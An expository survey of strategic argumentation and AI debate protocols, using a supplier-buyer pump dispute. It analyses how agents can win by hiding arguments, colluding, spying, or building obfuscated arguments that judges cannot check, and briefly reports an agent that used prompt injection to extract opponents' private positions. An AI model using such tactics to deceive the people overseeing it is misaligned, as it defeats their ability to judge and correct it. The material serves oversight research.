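The best rule for a single speaker requires passes on any two of tests 1, 2 and 3, or on both 4 and 5. Any batch with three passes can meet it, so the only mistakes are four bad batches that get through. In the simultaneous format, the best rule leaves ten combinations in which neither agent has a sure way to win. Each counts as half a mistake because it has an even chance of going wrong.

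Taking turns works best, but only with a peculiar rule:

| The supplier's agent shows a pass on | The buyer's agent wins only by showing a failure on |
|---|---|
| Test 1 | Test 2 |
| Test 2 | Test 3 or 5 |
| Test 3 | Test 4 |
| Test 4 | Test 2 or 5 |
| Test 5 | Test 1 or 4 |

The dialogue gives the wrong result in three cases. If the batch passes only tests 1 and 2, the supplier's agent can show test 1, and the buyer's agent has no winning reply. If the batch passes only tests 3 and 4, the supplier's agent can do the same with test 3. If the batch passes only tests 1, 3 and 5, which should be enough, the buyer's agent can answer whichever test the supplier's agent shows.

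Under this rule, a failure on test 2 defeats a pass on test 1, but a failure on test 3 does not, even though all five tests are equally informative. The outcome also depends on which agent presents which test. The supplier's agent wins if it shows a pass on test 1 and the buyer's agent replies with a failure on test 3, and it also wins if it shows a pass on test 3 and the buyer's agent replies with a failure on test 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule for this debate has at least one such pair of tests.

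This is because the choice of reply carries information. The buyer's agent could have won by showing a failure on test 2, so if it shows test 3 instead, the batch must have passed test 2. The listener then knows that the batch passed tests 1 and 2 and failed test 3. The batch is bad only if it failed both remaining tests, so the chance that it is good is 3/4. Glazer and Rubinstein use this case in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* to illustrate why the listener has no reason to abandon the rule after hearing the debate. The 2001 paper also describes another stable way for the three parties to behave, which seems more natural but leads to seven mistakes. Announcing the better rule in advance would therefore help.

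People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. The opponent has cited an expert report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with an equally good report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% thought Wednesday's was the better reply, although the day makes no difference to the quality of the evidence.

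Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that we don't see rules like the one in the table because real rules have to be easy to state in ordinary language. Their example is a debate about five cities, two of them in the Far East, in which the second speaker must answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. This is the best turn-taking rule that uses only those two categories, and it leads to seven mistakes. Software agents can follow an arbitrary table, so this limit may matter less for them, although their principals might find the table hard to trust.

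A different kind of move removes the mistakes. The supplier's agent must name three tests that it says the batch passed, and the buyer's agent wins if and only if it can show that the batch failed one of them. A batch is good exactly when it has passed at least three tests, so the supplier's agent can defend a bad batch only with a false claim, which the buyer's agent will refute. This works only because the buyer's agent knows all the results. In the original pump case, the buyer's agent has seen none of them, so the supplier's agent could name any three tests and win.

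*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a situation closer to that one. The speaker knows two values that the listener doesn't, and the listener can check at most one of them. Suppose the pumps have one score for their bearings and another for their seals, each independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the batch is good enough if the two scores add up to at least 1. If the buyer's agent checks one score at random and accepts the batch when that score is at least 1/2, it makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time.

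The buyer's agent can do better by letting the supplier's agent choose which score to reveal. The supplier's agent will reveal the higher one, so the buyer's agent should require a higher score. With a threshold t of at least 1/2, it wrongly accepts a batch with probability (1 − t)² and wrongly rejects one with probability (2t − 1)²/2. The total probability of error is smallest at t = 2/3, where it is 1/6. But the buyer's agent must be able to verify the score, because a supplier's agent that could invent one would always report at least 2/3.

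## Whether rules can make honest arguing the best strategy

Glazer and Rubinstein chose the rules of a small debate so that the listener would make as few mistakes as possible, given that both debaters wanted to win. Economists call this kind of work mechanism design. A mechanism is a procedure that turns the reports of self-interested parties into an outcome, as an auction turns bids into a sale. It is strategy-proof if truthful disclosure is each party's best strategy whatever the others do. (A later section covers whether language models bid truthfully in auctions with this property.)

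*Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) was the first paper to apply mechanism design to argumentation frameworks. In its model, each agent privately holds a set of arguments. All agents submit arguments at the same time, and each may leave some out. A judge pools the submissions and computes the grounded extension. The goal is to reach the verdict that would follow if every argument were submitted, so the procedure works as intended if no agent can gain by hiding arguments.

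### Winning by hiding an argument

Agents can gain by hiding arguments, as Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé show in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. They give each agent one focal argument. The agent wins if the judge accepts that argument and doesn't care about anything else. Their example is a chain of four arguments, each defeating the next, in which one agent holds the first and the last. The dispute about the test rig has the same shape if three agents hold its arguments as follows:

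| Argument | Held by | Defeats |
|---|---|---|
| D: A certificate shows that the rig was correctly calibrated | Supplier's agent | C |
| C: The rig in the third test was out of calibration, so its result does not count | An inspector's agent | B |
| B: The third report is a failure, so the two passes do not settle the matter | Buyer's agent | A |
| A: Two test reports are passes, so the batch meets the requirement | Supplier's agent | None |

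The supplier's agent wants the judge to accept A, and the other two agents each want their only argument accepted. If everyone reveals everything, the grounded extension is {B, D}, as calculated earlier, and the supplier's agent loses. If the supplier's agent withholds the certificate, the extension is {A, C}. It then wins without having said anything false, because it left another agent's mistake uncorrected.

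If the inspector's agent says nothing, D has nothing to defeat. If the buyer's agent says nothing, A has no attacker. The supplier's agent therefore does at least as well by hiding D, whatever the others reveal.

A longer dialogue would not solve the problem. An agent that holds the certificate can behave exactly like an agent that doesn't, and for the second agent {A, C} is the correct verdict. Rahwan and Larson rely on the revelation principle, a standard theorem that a one-shot procedure with truthful reports can produce any verdict that some other procedure can reliably produce. Since the one-shot procedure fails here, extra rounds of questions and answers will fail too, unless the rules add something from outside the argument, such as a fine for concealment.

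### When hiding never pays

Rahwan and colleagues prove that the procedure is strategy-proof exactly when the following holds for every agent i, every part S of its arguments, and every set A₋ᵢ that the other agents might reveal. Here fᵢ is the agent's focal argument and GE is the grounded extension:

If fᵢ ∉ GE(Aᵢ ∪ A₋ᵢ), then fᵢ ∉ GE((Aᵢ \ S) ∪ A₋ᵢ).

The condition means that an agent that loses after revealing everything would also lose after holding something back. This nearly restates strategy-proofness, and Rahwan and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply. They therefore add a condition that one can check on the graph. An argument indirectly defeats another if a path with an odd number of arrows leads from the first to the second, as the three arrows from D to A do. The procedure is strategy-proof if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its own focal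 argument.

The proof depends on how adding an argument to a framework affects its grounded extension. If A is in the extension, a new argument can remove it only by defeating A or something that helps to defend A, and in both cases a path of odd length leads from the new argument to A. Suppose an agent reveals its focal argument alone and then adds its other arguments one at a time. If none of them directly or indirectly defeats the focal argument, no addition can turn a win into a loss, though some may turn a loss into a win. Revealing everything is therefore at least as good as revealing less.

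The graph condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the supplier's agent also has an argument E, that the pump in the third test came from a different batch. E defeats B, so the judge accepts A whether or not the certificate is disclosed. D still indirectly defeats A, but the supplier's agent gains nothing by hiding it.

These conditions are a problem for the buyer because they depend on which arguments the agents hold, and the person writing the rules doesn't choose those. In the original pump case, the supplier's agent has the failed report in its own files, so it holds B, which defeats A directly. The theorem mostly covers agents that have nothing damaging to disclose. Even for them, strategy-proofness only means that honesty is no worse than the alternatives, so an agent may still keep quiet if disclosure makes no difference to it.

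The condition under which honesty is the best strategy also depends on what agents want. Rahwan and Larson had earlier assumed that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, as a politician might. They prove that full disclosure is then the best strategy if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats another of its own. They also state the converse, but their proof uses a single graph, and the case with E seems to be an exception. In that case, the supplier's agent gets A, D and E accepted by revealing all three, and it would get fewer accepted if it hid any of them.

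### If agents can also lie

So far, agents can hide arguments but cannot invent them. Rahwan and Larson assume an outside verifier who can check whether an agent is in a position to make an argument, and who removes any agent caught making one up. They compare inventing an argument to perjury, which at the very least discredits the rest of the witness's testimony. For the pumps, the laboratory could act as verifier by confirming which reports it issued. A verifier can ask for the evidence behind an argument, but it does not help against hiding, because it has nothing to examine when an agent withholds an argument. Rahwan and Larson consider hiding almost impossible to detect in practice.

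Without a verifier, an agent can submit any set of arguments in the framework, including arguments it doesn't hold. The exact condition then becomes stricter: if an agent loses by honestly revealing everything, it must also lose with every other set it could submit. Rahwan and colleagues prove that two simpler conditions are together sufficient:

- No agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument.
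- No argument that an agent lacks directly or indirectly defends its focal argument, meaning that no path with an even number of arrows leads from one to the other.

The second condition removes the incentive to lie by requiring that an agent already hold every argument that could help it. Suppose the supplier's agent holds only A and the buyer's agent holds B. C defends A by defeating B, so the supplier's agent has a reason to claim that the rig was faulty, even without evidence. The condition fails whenever an objection has a possible answer that the agent can't honestly give. Since a language model can write a plausible answer to almost any objection, the condition will probably rarely hold in free-text disputes. When it fails, protection against lies has to come from the verifier.

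### Judges that must choose between verdicts

When two arguments defeat each other and no other argument affects them, the grounded extension contains neither. A less cautious judge could use preferred extensions. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that do not defeat one another and together answer every attack on the set, and it cannot be enlarged without losing one of these properties. In this case there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, and the judge has to choose between them.

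Pan, Larson and Rahwan prove in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that no fixed rule for picking an outcome can be neutral between agents and between arguments. Picking at random is neutral, but it gives agents new reasons to hide arguments. In one of the paper's examples, seven agents hold eight arguments between them. The agent with two arguments has a one-in-three chance of winning if it reveals both, and a one-in-two chance if it hides its non-focal argument. The hidden argument does not directly or indirectly defeat the focal one, so the graph condition from the previous theorem no longer ensures honesty under random picking.

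Pan and colleagues can guarantee full disclosure under random choice only if no path of arrows, followed in either direction, connects an agent's focal argument to its other arguments. Those other arguments then have no bearing on the point the agent cares about. They get much better results for the ideal extension, which has the same sufficient conditions for honesty as the grounded extension. The ideal extension is a cautious selection from the arguments that all preferred extensions share. A designer who wants agents to disclose what they know therefore has some reason to choose a cautious method of evaluation.

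### Pooling several evaluations

A buyer might instead give one complete file to several reviewing agents and combine their opinions. No reviewer can then hide arguments from the others, but a reviewer can still misstate its own view. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) compares such reviewers to jurors, and the agents in Rahwan and Larson's model to litigators.

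Each reviewer labels every argument as accepted, rejected or undecided. Awad and colleagues study three ways of combining the labels. The most cautious, the sceptical operator, first keeps the labels that all reviewers agree on and marks every other argument undecided. It then changes a label to undecided if the remaining labels don't support it. An argument stays accepted only if all its attackers are rejected, and stays rejected only if at least one of its attackers is accepted.

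A reviewer can gain by lying in this second step. Suppose two reviewers agree that the failed test doesn't count, but one thinks the rig was too hot and the other thinks it was too cold. These explanations defeat each other. Both reviewers accept the batch, but they share no reason for setting the failure aside, so the sceptical operator leaves everything undecided. If the first reviewer pretends to believe that the rig was too cold, the two reports match and the batch passes. The first reviewer then disagrees with the result on two arguments instead of four, and the second gets exactly the result it wanted.

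Awad and colleagues call such a lie benevolent, because it leaves no other agent worse off and at least one better off. They assume that each reviewer wants a result as close as possible to its own sincere opinion, and they define closeness in eight ways. The sceptical operator is strategy-proof under the two definitions on which a flat contradiction is worse than an undecided verdict and no amount of agreement elsewhere makes up for it. Under those two, the first reviewer would not want to trade its view of the rig for a decision. Under the other six, agents can gain by lying, but every such lie is benevolent. The two bolder operators can be manipulated under all eight definitions, and the lies can harm others.

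These results don't cover a reviewer that the supplier has bribed, since such a reviewer wants the batch accepted whatever it thinks of it. The sceptical operator still offers some protection, because one corrupt reviewer cannot get an argument accepted if the others don't accept it. But a reviewer working for a rival supplier could block any acceptance by marking the argument undecided.

### Choosing what to argue is hard

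Even if rules can't remove the incentive to cheat, cheating might still be too hard to plan. The idea comes from voting theory, where Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that a voter may give up on manipulating an election if working out how takes too much computation.

Arguing well is already hard for an honest agent that doesn't know what the other side knows. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a murder suspect. The prosecutor has found the suspect's ID card near the scene, and the suspect replies that somebody stole it. The suspect later claims to have been at a facility at the time of the murder. This alibi gives the prosecutor the premise that was missing, because the facility admits nobody without an ID card, and the prosecutor can now argue that the card wasn't stolen.

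In their model, the two sides share the facts, and each has private rules for drawing conclusions. They take turns, and at each turn a player must reveal a selection of its rules that makes its own claim provable from everything revealed so far. A player that can't do so loses. Neither saying little nor saying a lot is always best, as two versions of the pump dispute can show:

- The supplier's agent can argue for durability from the two passes or from the ceramic seals. The buyer's agent knows that ceramic seals crack in the cold, and both know that the pumps are going to a cold site. If the supplier's agent mentions the seals, it gives the buyer's agent an objection. It should cite only the passes.
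- The buyer's agent can argue that orders from before March have the old casing, and that this model doesn't last with the old casing. The supplier's agent can answer that this model never had the old casing. If it cites only the passes, it leaves itself open to the objection. If it also says this about the casing, the objection fails.

With n private rules, there are 2ⁿ possible selections. Governatori and colleagues prove that deciding whether any of them works is NP-complete. Checking one selection is easy, because the time needed to work out what follows from a set of rules grows in proportion to the size of the set. But no known method finds a successful selection quickly in every case. The proof translates a problem already known to be NP-complete into a choice of rules. In that problem, an agent must give up some of its intentions to meet its obligations.

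### Collusion and espionage

*Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (Maher, 2016) applies the idea from voting to two kinds of corruption. In collusion, the two agents secretly agree on who will win and arrange their moves to look like a normal dispute. This harms the buyer if its own agent works for the supplier, perhaps because somebody tampered with it. In espionage, one agent learns the other's private arguments. Maher calls a game resistant to one of these kinds of corruption if working out how to exploit that corruption is in a higher complexity class than working out how to play honestly.

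For the grounded extension, he obtains the following results:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| An honest agent looks for a move that puts it ahead | NP-complete |
| Colluding agents look for a series of legal moves that ends with the chosen winner | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A spying agent looks for a strategy that wins whatever the other side plays | PSPACE-complete |

Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that each class in the table is harder than the one above it. Collusion is harder than an honest move because the colluders must find a series of moves, each of which puts its player ahead, that leaves the intended loser with no reply at the end. Espionage is harder still because the spy has to prepare for every reply, as in chess. By Maher's definition, the game is resistant to both.

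Maher also considers stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not defeat one another but defeat every argument outside the set. A framework can have several stable extensions or none. Espionage is still PSPACE-complete, and the game resists it. Maher found that the game also resists collusion if the proponent needs its argument in more than half of the stable extensions, but not if it needs the argument in all of them or if one is enough. *Strategic Argumentation* (Governatori, Maher and Olivieri, 2021) lists a higher complexity for collusion in that last case, which would make the game resistant there too.

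Both kinds of corruption involve misusing other people's secrets. Hiding one's own arguments is legitimate in this model, and Governatori and colleagues describe it in the 2021 work as an inherent feature of adversarial argument. The hardness results therefore do not protect the buyer from a supplier's agent that leaves out the failed test.

### Auditing the moves

Computational difficulty won't stop colluders that can get the result they want with one obvious trick. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, gives an example that fits the rig dispute if the buyer's agent now holds the calibration certificate. In normal play, the supplier's agent cites the two passes, the buyer's agent cites the failure, the supplier's agent blames the rig, and the buyer's agent wins by producing the certificate. To lose on purpose, the buyer's agent can cite the failure and volunteer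 that the company issuing such certificates is unreliable. When the supplier's agent then blames the rig, the buyer's agent can no longer win by producing the certificate.

Maher therefore proposes that an auditor check the moves against published standards. A standard is fair only if an honest agent never has to choose between following it and improving its chances. The game already implied one standard, that an agent may not give up while it still has a move that would put it ahead. Maher adds that an agent may play only minimal moves. A move is minimal if the agent could not drop any of the arguments in it and still be ahead. In the example, the failure alone puts the buyer's agent ahead, so the remark about certificates breaks the rule.

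The new standard does not make it harder for honest agents to win, because Maher proves that for every move with superfluous arguments there is a minimal move at least as good. An agent can hold back the extra arguments and play them later if it needs them. A rule that required the fewest possible arguments would be unfair. In another of Maher's examples, a player can answer two arguments with a single reply or with two separate ones. The single reply loses, because the opponent can defeat it with one more argument, while the two replies win. Both moves are minimal, so the standard allows either.

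With minimal moves, collusion is harder than honest play for all the aims that Maher studies under stable extensions, including those for which the original game gave no protection. The minimal-move standard has a public semantics because the auditor can check it from the transcript and the defeats between the arguments in it, although this check is computationally hard in the worst case. Enforcing the rule against giving up early requires access to an agent's private arguments. Governatori and colleagues suggest in the 2021 work that each client could check its own agent, so the auditor would not need to see these arguments.

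No set of fair standards can expose all collusion. Maher describes a game in which the opponent has two replies to the opening argument, one that wins and one that loses. A colluding agent can choose the losing reply and pass it off as bad luck. A standard that ruled out either reply would fix the winner in advance, so it could not be fair. He concludes that collusion seems to be detectable only in games whose players cannot influence who wins, and that in all others we must keep relying on computational difficulty.

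### Does worst-case difficulty protect anyone?

A worst-case result means that no known method is fast on every instance, but ordinary instances may still be easy. Cryptographers deal with this by generating keys at random so that nearly every key should be hard to break, but nobody selects the arguments in a purchase for their difficulty. The same problem arises in voting, where Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm argued in 2006 that no voting rule meeting some reasonable conditions is usually hard to manipulate.

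Many disputes are also small. An agent with ten private arguments has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 selections to consider, and one with twenty has about a million. Computing the grounded extension is fast, so a program can try them all. Kokusho and Takahashi's simulations of deception, described earlier, covered every possible dialogue in disputes with fewer than 20 arguments. For larger disputes, a program could translate the choice of a move into a standard logic problem and use an existing solver, since these can often handle large practical instances of NP-complete problems. Playing honestly is itself NP-complete, so an agent that can argue competently in a large dispute must already have some way to handle problems this hard.

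A cheat also doesn't need to solve the problem in Maher's table, which is to find a strategy that wins against every possible reply. Better odds may be enough for an agent that spies on its opponents. In the MIT negotiation competition, one successful agent used prompt injection to get its opponents' private positions, and it could benefit from them without planning for everything the opponents might do. Colluders need only one convincing series of moves in the dispute at hand, and they can play normally if they don't find one.

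The same goes for heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee. Governatori and colleagues note that an agent can choose better moves with the help of a model of its opponent, although this leaves the worst-case complexity unchanged. A language model could pick up such shortcuts in training if its developers rewarded it for winning many disputes. Maher's results are theorems about exact solutions, so they don't indicate how often a learned strategy would succeed. To find out, a company could train agents to collude or to exploit leaked arguments, and measure how often they win and how often the auditor catches them. (A later section covers agents that use difficulty as a weapon.)

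## Overload and obfuscated arguments

Difficulty may deter a cheat, but a cheat can also use it against the listener. For example, a cheat can bury the failed test on page 2,900 of a 4,000-page file without breaking the rules or saying anything false. Prakken's looser protocol also allows this tactic, because a speaker who is already ahead may keep adding arguments.

A limit on length would stop the crudest overload, but not a short argument that is too hard to check.

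### Checks that may never finish

A. Kuipers and the computer scientist Jörg Denzinger studied such arguments in papers from 2010 and 2017, and Denzinger summarises the work in *Malicious Argumentation*. Their agents argue in an expressive logic such as first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" and "some". To attack a statement, an agent presents a set of formulas that together contradict it. The listener has to check that they do, and that the formulas don't contradict one another. Contradictory premises imply everything in classical logic, so without the second check a speaker could use them to attack any statement.

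Both checks are undecidable, which means that no program can settle every case. A program that searches for a contradiction will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and an agent can't tell from its progress whether it will end. Agents therefore stop at a fixed limit of time or memory and apply a default answer.

Malicious argumentation means making an argument complicated enough to hit that limit. Suppose the buyer's agent accepts whatever it can't finish checking. The supplier's agent could submit a model of seal wear made of several hundred formulas, two of which contradict each other, though only a very long chain of inferences would reveal the conflict. The supplier's agent could use this model to "prove" that the seals last five years, or any other length of time.

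If the buyer's agent instead rejects whatever it can't finish checking, it will reject the phony model, but also valid models that are too complicated to check. Denzinger warns that an agent with this default will become more and more isolated. Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because the manipulator can add more complexity.

Putting the burden of proof on the speaker would partly solve this problem. Finding a proof may take forever, but checking a written proof is quick relative to its length. A rule could treat unfinished checks as failed by default and let the speaker try again with a step-by-step derivation. This would work for showing that the formulas contradict the statement, but not always for showing that they are consistent with one another, because first-order logic has no general method for proving consistency. The derivation may also be too long for anyone to read.

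### Letting an opponent choose what to check

When a judge can't read a whole argument, an opponent might point to the part that is wrong. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In a judged debate, two agents argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. The recursive version works as follows:

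1. One debater makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that together support it.
2. The opponent picks the subclaim that it considers false.
3. The first debater splits that subclaim, the opponent picks again, and so on until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check.
4. If this claim is true, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

If claims are split six times, into ten subclaims each time, the full argument contains a million of the smallest claims, and the judge checks one. A buyer and a supplier could use the same procedure, with the testing laboratory as judge. But the procedure works only if the opponent can tell which subclaim is false. The 2018 paper assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always tell.

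Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe what happened when they tried debate with people in 2020. The debaters argued about physics questions. The judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they couldn't simply work out the answers themselves. Dishonest debaters found several tricks, and the researchers changed the rules in response:

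| Trick | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Giving evasive answers and steering away from weak points | Each round consists of explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater pays part of its score to choose where the debate goes next |

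Researchers found no rule that prevents obfuscated arguments, in which a debater splits a flawed argument into so many hard steps that nobody can locate the flaw with reasonable effort. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say where the argument goes wrong.

Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one to challenge. The debater can split both assertions again in a similar way, and after seven rounds there are 2⁷ = 128 claims, only one of them false.

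Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its prime factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has none below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would need information that helps to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why failing to find an error proves so little here. They saw no comparable giveaway in the physics debates.

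Rejecting every long argument would not have worked, because the honest arguments were long too. Two written examples had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument complete, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim to side with the honest debater. Honest and obfuscated arguments look nearly identical to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that an error is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and almost any step the judge checks turns out to be correct.

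### One false subclaim in a hundred

Suppose the supplier's agent claims that the batch will last five years and splits this into 100 subclaims, one for each part of the pump. A pump from the batch broke down in an endurance run, but it was scrapped before anyone found out which part had failed. Both agents know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. The laboratory can examine only one part.

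The buyer's agent can only guess which subclaim is weak, so the supplier's agent wins 99 out of 100 debates about a claim that both know to be false. The laboratory would have to examine 50 subclaims to have an even chance of finding the weak one. If each subclaim rested on another 100, a single guess would succeed one time in 10,000.

The buyer's agent could offer the endurance run as its own argument. But the supplier's agent could reply that some step of that argument must be wrong, without saying which, and the judge would then face the same complaint from both sides.

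Suppose instead that the buyer's agent can give a probability for each subclaim rather than having to pick one. It rates all 100 subclaims at 0.99. If we treat them as independent, for illustration, the probability that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The buyer's agent can therefore doubt the whole argument without disputing any particular subclaim.

The subclaims in this story are not independent. Exactly one is false, so the probability that all are true is 0, although each has a probability of 0.99 on its own. If the subclaims could only fail together, the same individual probabilities would give the whole claim a probability of 0.99. The individual probabilities therefore don't determine how likely the whole claim is to be true. To settle that, the buyer's agent has to give a joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.

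### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, build a protocol around such estimates. The prover answers a yes-or-no question and defends the answer. The estimator never has to find a flaw and only states probabilities. The designer chooses a number ρ, which determines how fragile an argument may be, and sets r = 1/ρ. If the prover splits claims d times, the debate goes as follows:

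1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability p that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with probability p produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover receives rᵈ⁺¹.
2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a joint distribution for the subclaims.
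4. A random draw from this distribution makes each subclaim true or false. A rule that everyone has agreed on then determines whether the current claim comes out true (v = 1) or false (v = 0).
5. The prover receives rᵏ(v − p) if it called p too low, the negative of this if it called p too high, and nothing if it called p about right. Here k counts the rounds down from d to 1.
6. The prover picks a subclaim. The estimator's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debate returns to step 2.
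7. After d splits, the prover says once more whether p is too low, too high or about right, and the judge decides the remaining claim. The payment follows the same formula, with k = 0 and the judge's answer as v.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The weight rᵏ grows by a factor of ρ each round, so the judge's decision counts most.

In the pump argument with one split, the supplier's agent is the prover and answers that the batch is durable. The buyer's agent sets p = 0, so the first payment is 0. It then gives the distribution in which exactly one part is weak and each part is equally likely to be the weak one. Every draw makes the claim false, which agrees with p = 0, so the second payment is also 0. The prover then picks a part and calls 0.99 too low. It gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. If the prover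 had admitted at the start that the batch was not durable, it would have earned r².

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the protocol:

- **Completeness.** Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is stable, in a sense defined below. If it is honest, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. This holds for all but a small share of questions.
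- **Soundness.** For every prover strategy, some estimator strategy limits the prover's average payoff to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a small margin that the designer chooses.

A prover that lies on a fifth of the questions earns at most 0.8/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η on average. Because soundness does not require the prover's argument to be stable, obfuscation does not help a dishonest prover.

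Completeness holds because an estimator that starts with a wrong probability must either switch to a correct one later or still have a wrong estimate when the judge checks it. The honest prover follows the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest off. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so the prover gains more when the estimator's error is exposed than it lost in earlier rounds.

The soundness guarantee has other limits. The size of the estimator in the proof grows in proportion to q · 2³ᵠ · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. Splitting a claim into 100 parts would give a factor of 2³⁰⁰, so in practice the prover would have to use small splits over several rounds. Seven rounds of two-way splits would produce 128 claims with a factor of only 2⁶ = 64. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting estimates against the true answers,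 which nobody has for hard questions. Finally, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a lie about a particular batch.

A more serious problem for a buyer is that the proof assumes the estimator can draw on the prover's abilities. In the discussion of an earlier version, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving explains that the estimator must know what the prover knows, and that this condition fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. Suppose the supplier's private files identify the weak part. Its agent can falsely claim that the batch is durable, pick that part and call 0.99 too high. When the laboratory confirms that the part is weak, the agent earns 0.99, far more than it could get by honestly conceding at the start if ρ is 4. The protocol is thus better suited to two copies of one model than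 to agents with rival principals and separate files.

### Which true arguments fail

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the definition of stability. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. This must hold for every ε > 0 and every joint distribution over the subclaims' answers.

Suppose a batch counts as durable if it passes more than half of 30 tests, and it has passed 20. The result is overturned only if at least five of those passes are wrong. If a random five of the 20 are wrong, each pass has only a 5/20 = 1/4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to be wrong. No other distribution of errors makes the conclusion more likely to be wrong for the same ε, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4. If the batch had passed only 16 tests, one wrong pass would overturn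 the result, and ρ would have to be 16. For the argument from 100 parts, all of which must last, ρ would have to be 100.

The earlier definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of a subclaim given the answers to others. This caused an error in the main theorem, which co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. In the pump example, suppose all 100 parts are sound. An estimator that predicts exactly one weak part, equally likely to be any of them, is off by only 0.01 on each part. But it gives the hundredth part no chance of being sound if the first 99 are, when the correct probability is 1. The corrected definition counts this distribution as a small error, so a stable argument has to withstand it.

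An honest supplier with 100 sound parts can therefore fail to earn the guaranteed payoff. If the buyer's agent insists on the same distribution as before, the supplier's agent can pick any part, show it is sound, and gain 0.01. With ρ = 4 and one split, an honest prover with a stable argument would get at least 1/4² = 0.0625. The designer could admit the fragile argument by setting ρ = 100, but that would lower the guarantee to 0.0001, and it would take many more debates to distinguish honesty from lying. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to produce a useful signal.

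The protocol thus rejects true arguments in which a single error would invalidate the conclusion, including safety arguments that need every barrier to hold and most step-by-step mathematical proofs. Barnes, replying to the 2025 version, wrote that it doesn't solve the examples from the original experiments. For her, as in Denzinger's dilemma, the problem was always how to accept long honest arguments, because a judge can stop dishonest ones by ignoring everything that looks obfuscated. The new protocol still rejects by default, but it can accept some arguments that are too long to read.

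How restrictive this is depends on whether a true claim usually has at least one stable argument. Completeness requires only one good argument, so the honest supplier might, for example, replace its argument about 100 parts with one based on 30 endurance tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is realistic where a conclusion rests on many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. For mathematical steps, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

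### Writing the argument out in full

An earlier protocol, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), avoids obfuscation without such a stability condition. The first debater must write out every step of an argument in a form that a person could check. The opponent reads all the steps and points to one, and the judge looks only at that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation and the judge needs far less.

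The protocol works well for the 4,000-page file. If the buyer's agent can read all of it, it can direct the laboratory or its own principal to page 2,900, so the human has only one page to read. But the protocol protects only the judge from overload, since the buyer's agent still has to read the whole file.

In one variant, the judge doesn't have to handle the full record of a calculation. The first debater states what the calculation should look like halfway through, and the opponent says whether the error comes before or after that point. They repeat this within the chosen half, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. An honest opponent can always choose the correct half because it has run the whole calculation itself, but it has no such calculation to compare with an obfuscated argument.

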